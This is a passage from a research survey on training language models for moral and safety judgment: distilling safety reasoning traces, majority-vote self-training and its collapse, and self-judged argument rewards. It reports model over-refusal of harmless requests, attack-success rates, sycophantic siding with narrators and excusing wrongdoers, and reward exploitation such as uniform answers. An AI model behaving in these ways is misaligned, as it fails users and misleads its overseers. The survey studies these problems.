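The method needs requests that someone has already sorted into harmful and harmless, and moral dilemmas don't come sorted this way. The instruction gives the student the verdict, so the student only has to supply the reasons. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and kept only requests for which all five sampled answers were safe, Qwen3-8B's errors rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%. That filter mostly selected requests the model already handled well.

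Some developers repeat the process. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model writes reasoning traces about safety rules, a moderation model filters them, and the original model trains on the ones that remain. The trained model then writes the traces for the next round.

Students can also surpass a teacher in one respect by learning only part of its behavior. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher pushed so strongly toward refusal that it rejected nearly all harmless instructions. The students became safer without becoming overcautious. But the base model had not been overcautious either, so the students combined the teacher's refusals with good judgment they already had. The result doesn't show that distillation can create judgment that neither model had before.

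### Whether students learn the reasoning or its format

A student model that cites a policy may have learned to reason about harm, or only to write text that looks like such reasoning. Researchers have tried to find out which by removing, shortening or corrupting the reasoning traces.

Wang and colleagues trained three reasoning models on STAR-1 with and without the traces. On average, 93% of the models' replies were safe with the traces and 74% without them. Three ordinary chat models did better when trained on answers alone, giving 97% safe replies compared with 93% when trained on traces. The traces seem to help partly because they match the way a reasoning model normally responds. If they mainly taught reasons for refusing, both kinds of model should have benefited.

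Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared more kinds of trace. They trained four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. These are the averages over the four models:

| Traces in the training data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
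| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 told to refuse without hesitation | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Checklist traces from GPT-4o | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Refusal without a trace | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

The checklist gives a yes-or-no answer for each of eight kinds of harm. It worked about as well as the longer reasoning, so long deliberation seems unnecessary when a request falls into a familiar category of harm. The teacher changed along with the format, but in a test on the smallest student, short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked much better than ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces. A checklist would be much less useful for the tea quarrel, which involves none of those harms and requires weighing two considerations against each other.

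Leaving out the trace stopped nearly all attacks on Qwen3-14B but none on the 7-billion-parameter student, and it lowered average reasoning scores by almost nine points. The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. *SafeCoT* (2025) found that models that read images refused too much after training on bare refusals and did better with rule-based traces. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, including harmless examples affected over-refusal more than the type of trace did. The smallest student's over-refusal rate reached 55% without the 100 harmless requests in the training data.

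The content of a trace does matter, because small flaws in it carry over to the student. Ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces often rejected the harmful request itself but hesitated over a harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as an instruction to play a character. A safety filter removed other traces but let these through, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. When Zhang and colleagues removed every other type of flawed trace, the smallest student became no safer. Removing the hesitant ones as well cut successful attacks from 45% to 21%. A student trained on moral dilemmas could pick up similar flaws even from traces that reach a good verdict.

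How a developer shortens traces also matters. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of them after training on full traces and 33.6% after training without traces. When each trace was cut off at 500 characters, it completed 31.0%, and at 250 characters, 26.8%. The student may have learned to stop in the middle of a thought. A short trace written as a complete argument doesn't have this problem.

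Other results suggest that students learn a pattern of reasoning more than particular conclusions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that students trained on mathematics traces with wrong final answers did about as well as students trained on traces with right ones. For agents that use tools, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) replaced explicit safety checks with a general thinking step. Refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 59%, and performance on harmless tasks worsened. Models may therefore need to learn specific safety checks as well as the general habit of thinking before they act.

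The pattern can be quite shallow. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On some harmful requests, the first sentence of its reasoning trace almost completely determined whether it refused. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal every time and the other to compliance nearly every time. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model with the same teacher, so both students may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1.

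By contrast, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, including reinforcement learning, settled on its answer more gradually. The two models differ in other ways, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests where the outcome depended strongly on the trace. Still, a verdict that depends on the wording of one sentence is weak evidence that the student weighed the reasons in the rest of the trace.

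Checking only the student's answers would miss this kind of weakness. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited medical traces step by step and found that distillation improved the students' answers but worsened their written reasoning. The reasoning contained more errors even when the answer was right both before and after distillation. If a developer then uses the student to write traces for another model and filters them only by final answer, those errors will pass into the next round of training.

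## Training a model on its own majority answers

Filtering a small model's traces requires a safety model or a larger teacher. A developer who has neither can still sample many answers from a model, treat the most common one as correct and train the same model to give it. Voting alone adds very little accuracy on yes-or-no dilemmas, as with the model that went from 69% to 70%. Training on the majority answers could help more than voting alone, but it could also do more harm, because what a model learns from one question can change its answers to others.

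### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for any training that moves probability toward answers the model already rates highly. The model itself provides a score, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$, for each answer $y$ to a question $x$. A fully sharpened model, $\hat{\pi}$, gives the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

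The simplest score is the logarithm of the answer's probability. Training usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, and the best possible result is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here is an invented generator's view of the tea quarrel over three updates, each starting from the model that the last one produced:

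| Verdict | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one at fault | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| Man slightly at fault | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| Girlfriend at fault | 20% | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |

The order of the verdicts never changes. As with voting, the result depends on which verdict counts as right. The trained model is almost always right if the correct verdict is that no one is at fault, but almost never right if it is that the man is slightly at fault.

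Huang and colleagues accept that this process cannot create information the model lacks, but they argue that a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. There are so many possible long solutions that finding the model's most probable one may be computationally infeasible, while calculating the probability of a finished solution is easy. On mathematics problems, correct solutions by a small Phi model tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on solutions selected this way also improved performance.

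When a model gives only a moral verdict, a few samples are enough to find its most probable answer, so there is nothing hidden to recover. Full replies leave more to recover, but the most probable advice may just be the most conventional.

### Fixed labels and moving labels

The simplest way to train on a majority is supervised fine-tuning. The developer samples many traces for each question, keeps those that end in the most common answer, and trains the model on them. The labels come from the generator and stay the same throughout training.

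*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam et al., 2025) trains several copies of a model. The copies answer a question, discuss it and vote, and the winning answer becomes the label. Each copy then trains only on its own text, with some learning to write first answers and others to revise their answers after reading the rest. Because the copies train on different text, they stay more varied, and they kept improving over more rounds than a single model trained on its own answers. The main tests were in mathematics. On a moral question, the copies would still share one label, so their variety would not protect them from an error that most of them make.

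In reinforcement learning, the majority labels can change as the model trains. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025. They called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because a developer can apply it to the test questions themselves. At each step, the model samples a group of answers. Answers that match the group's majority receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Training then compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose eight samples on the tea split into five for "no one at fault", two for "man slightly at fault" and one for "girlfriend at fault". The average reward is 0.625, so training raises the probability of each of the five majority answers with a weight of 0.375 and lowers that of each of the other three with a weight of 0.625. The next group comes from the updated model, which is more likely to answer "no one at fault".

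### How a wrong majority grows

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that when a model is rewarded for giving its majority answer, the probability of its most likely answer tends to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. The most likely answer usually wins the vote, and each win raises its probability, which makes the next win more likely.

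Larger groups only make the wrong label more dependable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote of $m$ samples differs from the model's usual answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If a model is right 30% of the time, a vote of 64 samples has less than a 0.6% chance of producing the right label.

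*SIMIT* (2026) shows, in models that read images, that an update toward a wrong majority answer also lowers the correct answer's probability below its starting value. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) identifies an early period in which the model still gives the correct answer, but only in a minority of its responses, after which the wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse.

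A model can also earn the full reward without using the question. Zhang and colleagues point out that if it answered "0" to every mathematics problem, its answers would always agree. The same would be true if it answered "no one is at fault" for every Reddit quarrel.

### Why the method works on mathematics

These arguments apply to each question separately and don't explain some results. TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems. If training only made the model's most common answer to each problem more likely, the vote's accuracy should hardly have changed.

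*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the gain by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the gradients of many problems, where a gradient is the direction in which one problem would change the weights. All the problems share the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

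To test this, Wilson and colleagues took the same sampled answers and calculated two updates, one rewarding correct answers and one rewarding majority answers. They compared the directions of the updates using the cosine (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated). After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but the combined update still favored the correct answer on 82% of those 76.

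The following formula gives the size of the part of the update that points the wrong way, $R_\perp$, relative to the correct update:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size of one problem's error is $s_e$, and the typical size of its correct gradient is $s_g$. The alignment of errors across problems is $\rho_e$, roughly the average cosine between the errors of two problems, and $\rho_g$ is the same quantity for the correct gradients.

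Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, the two sizes are equal and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), $R_\perp$ falls from 0.22 with 256 problems to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct gradients, it falls only from 0.35 to 0.30, and no batch size can bring it below 0.30. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the alignment was 0.007 to 0.022 for the correct gradients and 0.0002 to 0.0004 for the errors, which is about what a random reward would give.

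Wilson and colleagues also corrupted correct rewards on purpose. In one version they flipped a share of them at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by a rule, treating the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the cosine with the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
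|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random mistakes did not change the direction of training, even when nearly a third of the rewards were wrong. When the same number of mistakes followed one rule, training pointed slightly away from the correct answers.

Majority training also helped on problems outside the training data. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It became wrong on only 4.4% of the other 68. Training therefore improved the model's judgment, at least in mathematics, in a way that voting without training could not have.

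Most of the gain from majority training still came from the model giving its old majority answer more reliably. Across all 500 test problems, majority training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from training on correct answers, which did much more to change which answer won.

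The training runs were short and used one model. Qwen models are also known to improve under rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so longer runs could drift further from the correct direction.

### Close races

When two answers are nearly tied at the start, chance can decide which one the model ends up with. Hwang, Park and colleagues studied this with ten-option exam questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026). They trained three small models on 500 questions each, usually one question at a time, until one option reached a probability of 95%. In some sets they kept training for 300 steps, and the models never changed their answer on any of the 1,792 questions where they had settled on one.

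For a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, they derive the chance that the runner-up wins:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

The initial gap $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one simulation, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time. With half the gap and the same noise, it would win about 40% of the time. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, because no single group of samples can move the model far.

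In a real network, updating one answer also changes the probabilities of the others, which can greatly change each answer's chance of winning. A simulation that accounts for this, run before training, predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. Questions also affect one another. When 64 questions shared weights, the answer that started in the lead won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. Questions that settled early pushed the others toward the answers they had settled on.

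A student's verdict on a close dilemma could therefore depend on the random seed. A developer can check for this, without knowing the right verdict, by training several students with different seeds. If they disagree about the tea, training has turned a near tie into a firm verdict by chance.

### Keeping rare answers alive

Developers can slow the collapse by rewarding variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, also from November 2026, worked out how strong this reward has to be. In their simplest case, the model earns more for an answer the more often other samples agree with it, while a second term of strength $c$ pulls all $n$ possible answers toward equal probability. There are three outcomes:

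- If $c$ is below $1/n$, training almost always ends with the initial favorite well ahead.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, every answer ends up equally likely.
- In between, the outcome depends on how large the favorite's lead was at the start.

With ten possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. None of these settings can turn a wrong majority into a right one, because the extra term treats all answers alike and preserves their order. In a network, training on one question can still change the order of the answers to another that shares its weights, but this simple model leaves that effect out.

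Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps, sampling eight answers per problem at each step. Without the bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer on between 66% and 79% of the problems they could track, compared with at most 2% with the bonus. The bonus also raised the share of problems on which at least one of 32 samples was right from 56% to 71%. But single answers were right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training.

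A separate model, trained to score mathematical reasoning, then chose the best of 32 answers. Its choice was right on 60.3% of problems when the answers came from the untrained model, 56.9% when they came from the model trained with the bonus, and 52.6% when they came from the model trained without it. A developer who may later have a good way to choose between answers should therefore keep a copy of the untrained model.

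The difference in training data may partly explain why these results look much worse than those of Wilson and colleagues. Hwang and Hwang's model saw each problem about 25 times, whereas Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps on a varied pool of about 29,000 problems. Wilson and colleagues expect repeating problems to be risky because the same errors can accumulate.

### Whether moral errors would cancel

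All these experiments used mathematics, science or exam questions, so any conclusion about moral dilemmas is an inference. Moral errors are probably more correlated than mathematical ones. A slip in algebra has little in common with a misread diagram, but a model that is too forgiving of people who mean well will make the same kind of mistake in quarrels about tea, money and housework. Such a bias is much more like the length rule than random flipping.

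Suppose the majority verdict is wrong on 200 of 1,000 quarrels. If 100 of those verdicts are too lenient and 100 are too harsh, the errors should largely cancel out. If 180 are too lenient and 20 too harsh, training pushes the model toward leniency, even on quarrels it used to judge correctly. Models can be this one-sided. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, GPT-4.1 put all the blame on the other party in about four out of five disputed posts.

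The format of moral verdicts adds to the risk. Moral datasets use the same few labels for every dilemma, so each wrong "acceptable" rewards the same word. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the answers to two problems are usually different numbers and a wrong label on one does not directly reward the wrong answer to the other. Hwang and Hwang saw a similar effect when they trained a small model on 64 multiple-choice questions at once. The model ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions, regardless of their content.

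On the other hand, some moral errors come from misreading the facts, and those probably do differ between dilemmas. The correct verdicts also push the model in useful directions, and could outweigh the bias for a while if it is mild.

A developer could measure this directly with the method Wilson and colleagues used:

1. Collect several hundred varied dilemmas on which a written specification or a large majority of people gives a clear verdict, and sample 16 answers to each from the model.
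2. For each dilemma, compute the gradient under the majority reward and under the trusted verdict. The difference is the error.
3. Calculate the average alignment of the errors, $\rho_e$, and compare it with the alignment under a random reward and with $\rho_g$.
4. Repeat the measurement with the verdict labels replaced by letters in random order. If the alignment disappears, the model had a habit of using certain words. If it remains, a moral bias is the more likely cause.

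An alignment close to the random level would suggest that majority training is about as safe on these dilemmas as on mathematics. An easier first check is to count how many wrong majorities are too lenient and how many are too harsh. Neither check covers contested dilemmas, which have no trusted verdict, and a model could have a different bias on those.

### Remedies without an answer key

*Outside checks* do the most to correct a wrong majority, because they add information that the vote lacks. In mathematics, a program can run the calculation. Lin and colleagues also list methods that train a second model to verify the answers. For a quarrel, such checks can compare an answer with the facts of the post and any written specification, but the developer still needs people to make the final judgment.

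*Weighting by confidence* needs no answer key, but it may make the errors more alike. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, the update from a plain majority reward had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the correct update. Rewarding confident answers gave 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length, and the corrected version fell to 0.76–0.79 on two Llama models. Confidence rewards favor a certain kind of answer on every question, which keeps errors from canceling.

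Zhang and colleagues reward an answer when the steps of its reasoning already point toward it. On a general knowledge test, about 82% of the steps in correct answers pointed toward the final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. This could backfire on moral questions, because reasoning written to justify a fixed opinion from the first sentence would score very well.

Du, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that using the whole spread of answers preserves information that a single label discards. The strongest results come from *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which changes the majority reward in three ways. It gives every sampled answer some weight, with more for frequent answers. It penalizes all 16 samples when fewer than three agree. It also reduces the influence of questions on which the original model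 was unsure.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 unlabeled mathematics problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics and science questions. Its average accuracy rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, close to the 51.4% it reached when trained with correct labels. When trained with TTRL instead, it reached 42.2%, and its accuracy collapsed after about 50 steps. When Yu and colleagues removed the weighting of all answers from their method, the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's. The average was 42.1% without the penalty and 47.7% without the adjustment for unsure questions.

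Much of this would not carry over to moral verdicts. If only two verdicts are possible, at least eight of 16 samples always agree, so the penalty never applies. The weighting would still move the model toward the majority verdict, only more gently, because raising the probability of one verdict lowers the other's, and the more frequent one has more weight. Reducing the influence of questions the model is unsure about does carry over, and it would help keep chance from deciding near ties. But it would also give the most influence to dilemmas the model is sure about, including any on which it is confidently biased.

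The developer can take a few precautions without an answer key, such as using many different dilemmas, not repeating them and stopping training early. Wilson and colleagues also recommend taking labels from the current model, because labels from the frozen original were nearly as accurate but gave much less of the correct update. Other evidence is mixed. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, labels fixed in advance did slightly better than labels updated during training, 43.1% against 42.2%.

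The developer can also track how often the model gives each verdict on dilemmas kept out of training. If "no one is at fault" climbs steadily from 50% to 70% of those answers, the model is probably learning a general preference for that verdict. People can then review a sample of the dilemmas on which the verdict changed, before the minority answers disappear.

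## Rewarding a model for moral arguments it judges good

Majority training ignores the reasons behind the verdicts, so it can discourage the only answer that mentions the girlfriend's fear of confiding in the man with the tea. A developer could instead reward the arguments the model judges best. That might correct a wrong majority if better arguments usually support better verdicts and the model can tell which arguments are better.

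De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea. They had a small Gemma 4 model write moral arguments, compare them with one another and train on the results. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve on any of their main measures and got slightly worse on two.

### From a novel to a reward

The training went as follows:

1. A larger Gemma model searched *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* for situations in which two duties conflict. It found 185.
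2. It also wrote each dilemma as logical formulas, with a premise $P$ and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A logic solver kept the dilemma only if each duty was compatible with the premise but the two duties together were not. This left 156 dilemmas with no easy compromise.
3. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. That made 780 prompts.
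4. For each prompt, the small model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework.
5. The same model then acted as the judge. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, which took 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
6. A statistical model turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength for each argument, and reinforcement learning made the stronger arguments more likely.

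The instructions for the first two steps include the example of a man who steals bread for a starving child. One duty requires him to steal it and the other forbids it, so he can fulfill either duty but not both. But the solver checks only the formulas, which are easy to get wrong. In the instructions' version, the premise states that the man stole the bread, which contradicts the duty not to steal, so the example would fail the check. The formulas also can't express that one duty outweighs the other, which is usually what someone making a moral judgment has to decide.

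The statistical model in the last step assumes that argument $i$ beats argument $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths, and $\nu$, which is greater than 1, leaves room for ties. If $\nu$ is 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie the other third. The reward is an argument's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the group's average. Training raises the probability of an argument if its reward is above the average of the other seven. The researchers applied these updates only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning trace.

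### What the judge preferred

Nothing outside the model corrects the judge during training, so the researchers first compared its judgments with people's. They used 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. The small model preferred the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented on about two-thirds of the pairs, and on those it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 55% for pairs with similar ratings to 93% for pairs with ratings far apart. The larger Gemma model agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4%), but its preference was the same in both orders on 89% of the pairs.

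The judge can recognize arguments that people rate highly, but a good argument can still support a wrong verdict. The judge's instructions list 15 criteria, such as clarity, relevant premises and replies to likely objections, but none directly concerns whether the verdict is right.

Training mainly changed how the model wrote. Training used each prompt twice, and in its later answers the model used "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after correcting for answer length. It used "because", "though" and "even if" less often, and "thus" more often. In an early answer about an execution, the model argued that people have unconditional worth because they are rational. In a later one, it declared that we must set aside sentimentality and calculations of benefit.

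"Must" and "should" had the strongest link to the reward of all the features that changed consistently. They became more frequent under all five frameworks, so the model seems to have learned a tone rather than a moral theory. The tone wasn't simply dogmatic, since "can", "may" and "might" also became more common overall. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words, while reasoning traces shrank from 392 to 265.

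### More decisive, but not more accurate

The researchers used three outside tests to compare the model before and after training. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, either chosen to demonstrate the desired behavior or picked at random.

| | Before training | After training | Untrained, four chosen examples | Untrained, four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
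| Verdict changes when the options swap places, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

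Training more than halved the effect of reordering on ambiguous dilemmas and made the model's advice much more direct. It barely changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story, which the researchers measured by giving the model each quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view.

A reply accepts the user's framing if it adopts the assumptions behind a question without challenging them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a longboarder who has had some bad falls and wants to become more fearless. One person replied that fear is a good ally, whereas GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. Training made Gemma slightly more likely to accept the user's framing.

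De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, which is the user's, but they did not test this explanation. The training dilemmas may have contributed, because they were presented as fact and gave the model no reason to doubt the narrator. After training, but not before, replies with longer traces were more likely to accept the user's framing.

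Two more runs produced the same pattern. One used AI-written dilemmas instead of ones from novels, and the other also trained the reasoning traces. Both models were about as stable under reordering as the first trained model, but they sided with the narrator about four percentage points more often.

The greater stability also didn't carry over to judging. On the human-written arguments, reversing the order of the two arguments changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who kept training with this judge would therefore get less reliable comparisons.

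#### Four examples instead of training

The four chosen examples made the untrained model more stable than training did, so training probably didn't create a new ability. The examples also did much more than training to stop the model from siding with the narrator. But they made it accept the user's framing far more often, and it called 32 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, compared with five without examples. The researchers used different examples for the dilemmas and the advice posts, so no single prompt produced all of these results.

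The random examples reduced the effect of reordering almost as much, but with them the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of its replies. Almost any set of examples may make a model's verdicts more stable, even if they teach it nothing about moral judgment.

### Telling the same story differently

Swapping two options is a mild test of consistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made 11 altered versions of each of their Reddit posts, keeping the central conflict the same. Minor edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the original prompt. Sentences meant to persuade the model changed 10.8%. Shifting the point of view changed many more, 24.3% on average. Even a version that stayed in the first person and only removed the forum's slang changed 21.3%.

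Most of these changes would matter to the person asking, since 58% of them reversed whether the models blamed the narrator. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. In the tea quarrel, an extreme case, the altered versions changed the models' verdicts 26 times, and in 24 of those the man went from blameless to blamed.

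Some changes in verdict are reasonable. A narrator who adds that most people say he overreacted gives the model new information about the quarrel, and this addition raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Blame also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator insisted that he had done nothing wrong, so the verdicts apparently didn't just follow the narrator's view of himself. A change of verdict is harder to defend when the story is only retold in the third person, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems.

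Models side with the narrator more when they aren't asked for a formal verdict. On a sample of the original posts, they blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a label, but in just 9.2% when they received only the post. In place of blame, they mostly gave supportive, practical advice. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models excused the poster in 42% of these cases, including one who had left bags of trash hanging from a tree in a park. Cheng and colleagues also found that the datasets developers use to teach models human preferences reward flattering replies, so models may have learned some of this from people.

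De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not test how often their model's verdicts change when someone rewords a dilemma or adds persuasive remarks. The drop from 14.3% to 6.6% therefore shows greater stability under only one mild change.

### How much the DeepMind result proves

The experiment used one small model and 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century Western novels, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs. A three-point drop on fables could partly reflect such a difference, although all three runs showed greater stability without better judgment.

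They also tested only one kind of reward, in which the model judges its own arguments. A larger judge that stays fixed during training would give steadier comparisons and might reward different arguments. The training task also differed from the tests. The model practiced arguing from an assigned framework, but in the tests it had to give its own verdict or advice, or state the moral of a fable.

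The measures of validity are open to dispute too:

- **Siding with the narrator** is a clear fault only if both narrators can't be right. A model that honestly thinks no one is to blame for the tea quarrel would clear the man when he tells the story and his girlfriend when she does.
- **Accepting the user's framing** is often fine. In Cheng and colleagues' data, people did so in 60% of their replies. The rate also depends heavily on who is judging. On the same replies from before training, the small Gemma model reported a rate of 5.2% and the larger one 54.3%, though both found an increase after training.
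- **Picking the moral of a fable** has an answer key, but it accepts only one moral per fable, and finding it takes reading comprehension as well as moral judgment.

I'm fairly convinced by the evidence that greater consistency did not improve the model's judgment in this experiment. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding good arguments makes a model's judgment worse.

### Other rewards for moral reasoning

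Other researchers have had more success with reinforcement learning, usually when the reward or the earlier training data contained information from people or stronger models. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers for meeting the expert-written criteria in *MoReBench*. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. A small model trained on GPT-5's gradings scored the answers, and it matched GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas. The best training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.44 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1.

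These are large gains, and they fit the earlier evidence that models know relevant considerations their answers leave out. But training and testing used the same kind of criteria, so the models may partly have learned how to satisfy those criteria. Their answers also followed a common template. In one dilemma, a brand offered a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues show six answers from models trained in three different ways. All six listed the pros and cons of praising and criticizing the dress, then recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. This is sensible advice, but a developer who wants a model to recognize several defensible answers would need to reward it for doing so.

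A reward can also teach a model to follow one moral theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 119 ambiguous dilemmas, using one theory at a time, and tested it on 50 new ones. The model received 3 points for choosing the action that Claude Sonnet 4 had derived from the theory, and up to 2 more for using the theory's vocabulary. Its score for following utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and its score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics didn't help, perhaps because the model already tended to follow it.

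The scores magnify differences between theories, so 0.964 does not mean that 96.4% of choices matched the labels. An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas. Still, the two successful runs show that a model can apply a theory to cases it has not seen. Applying a theory is different from judging well, because opposite verdicts can both count as success. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, and the utilitarian label is to kill him while the deontological label is to refuse.

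#### Coherence without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can improve without outside labels. Its method takes a model with no training as an assistant and searches for a set of true-or-false labels. The labels must not contradict one another, and the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. On everyday claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested.

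Alizadeh and colleagues then used labels like these to train a reward model. Its accuracy was 71% to 75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A chat model trained with their reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with a chat model trained with the human-label one.

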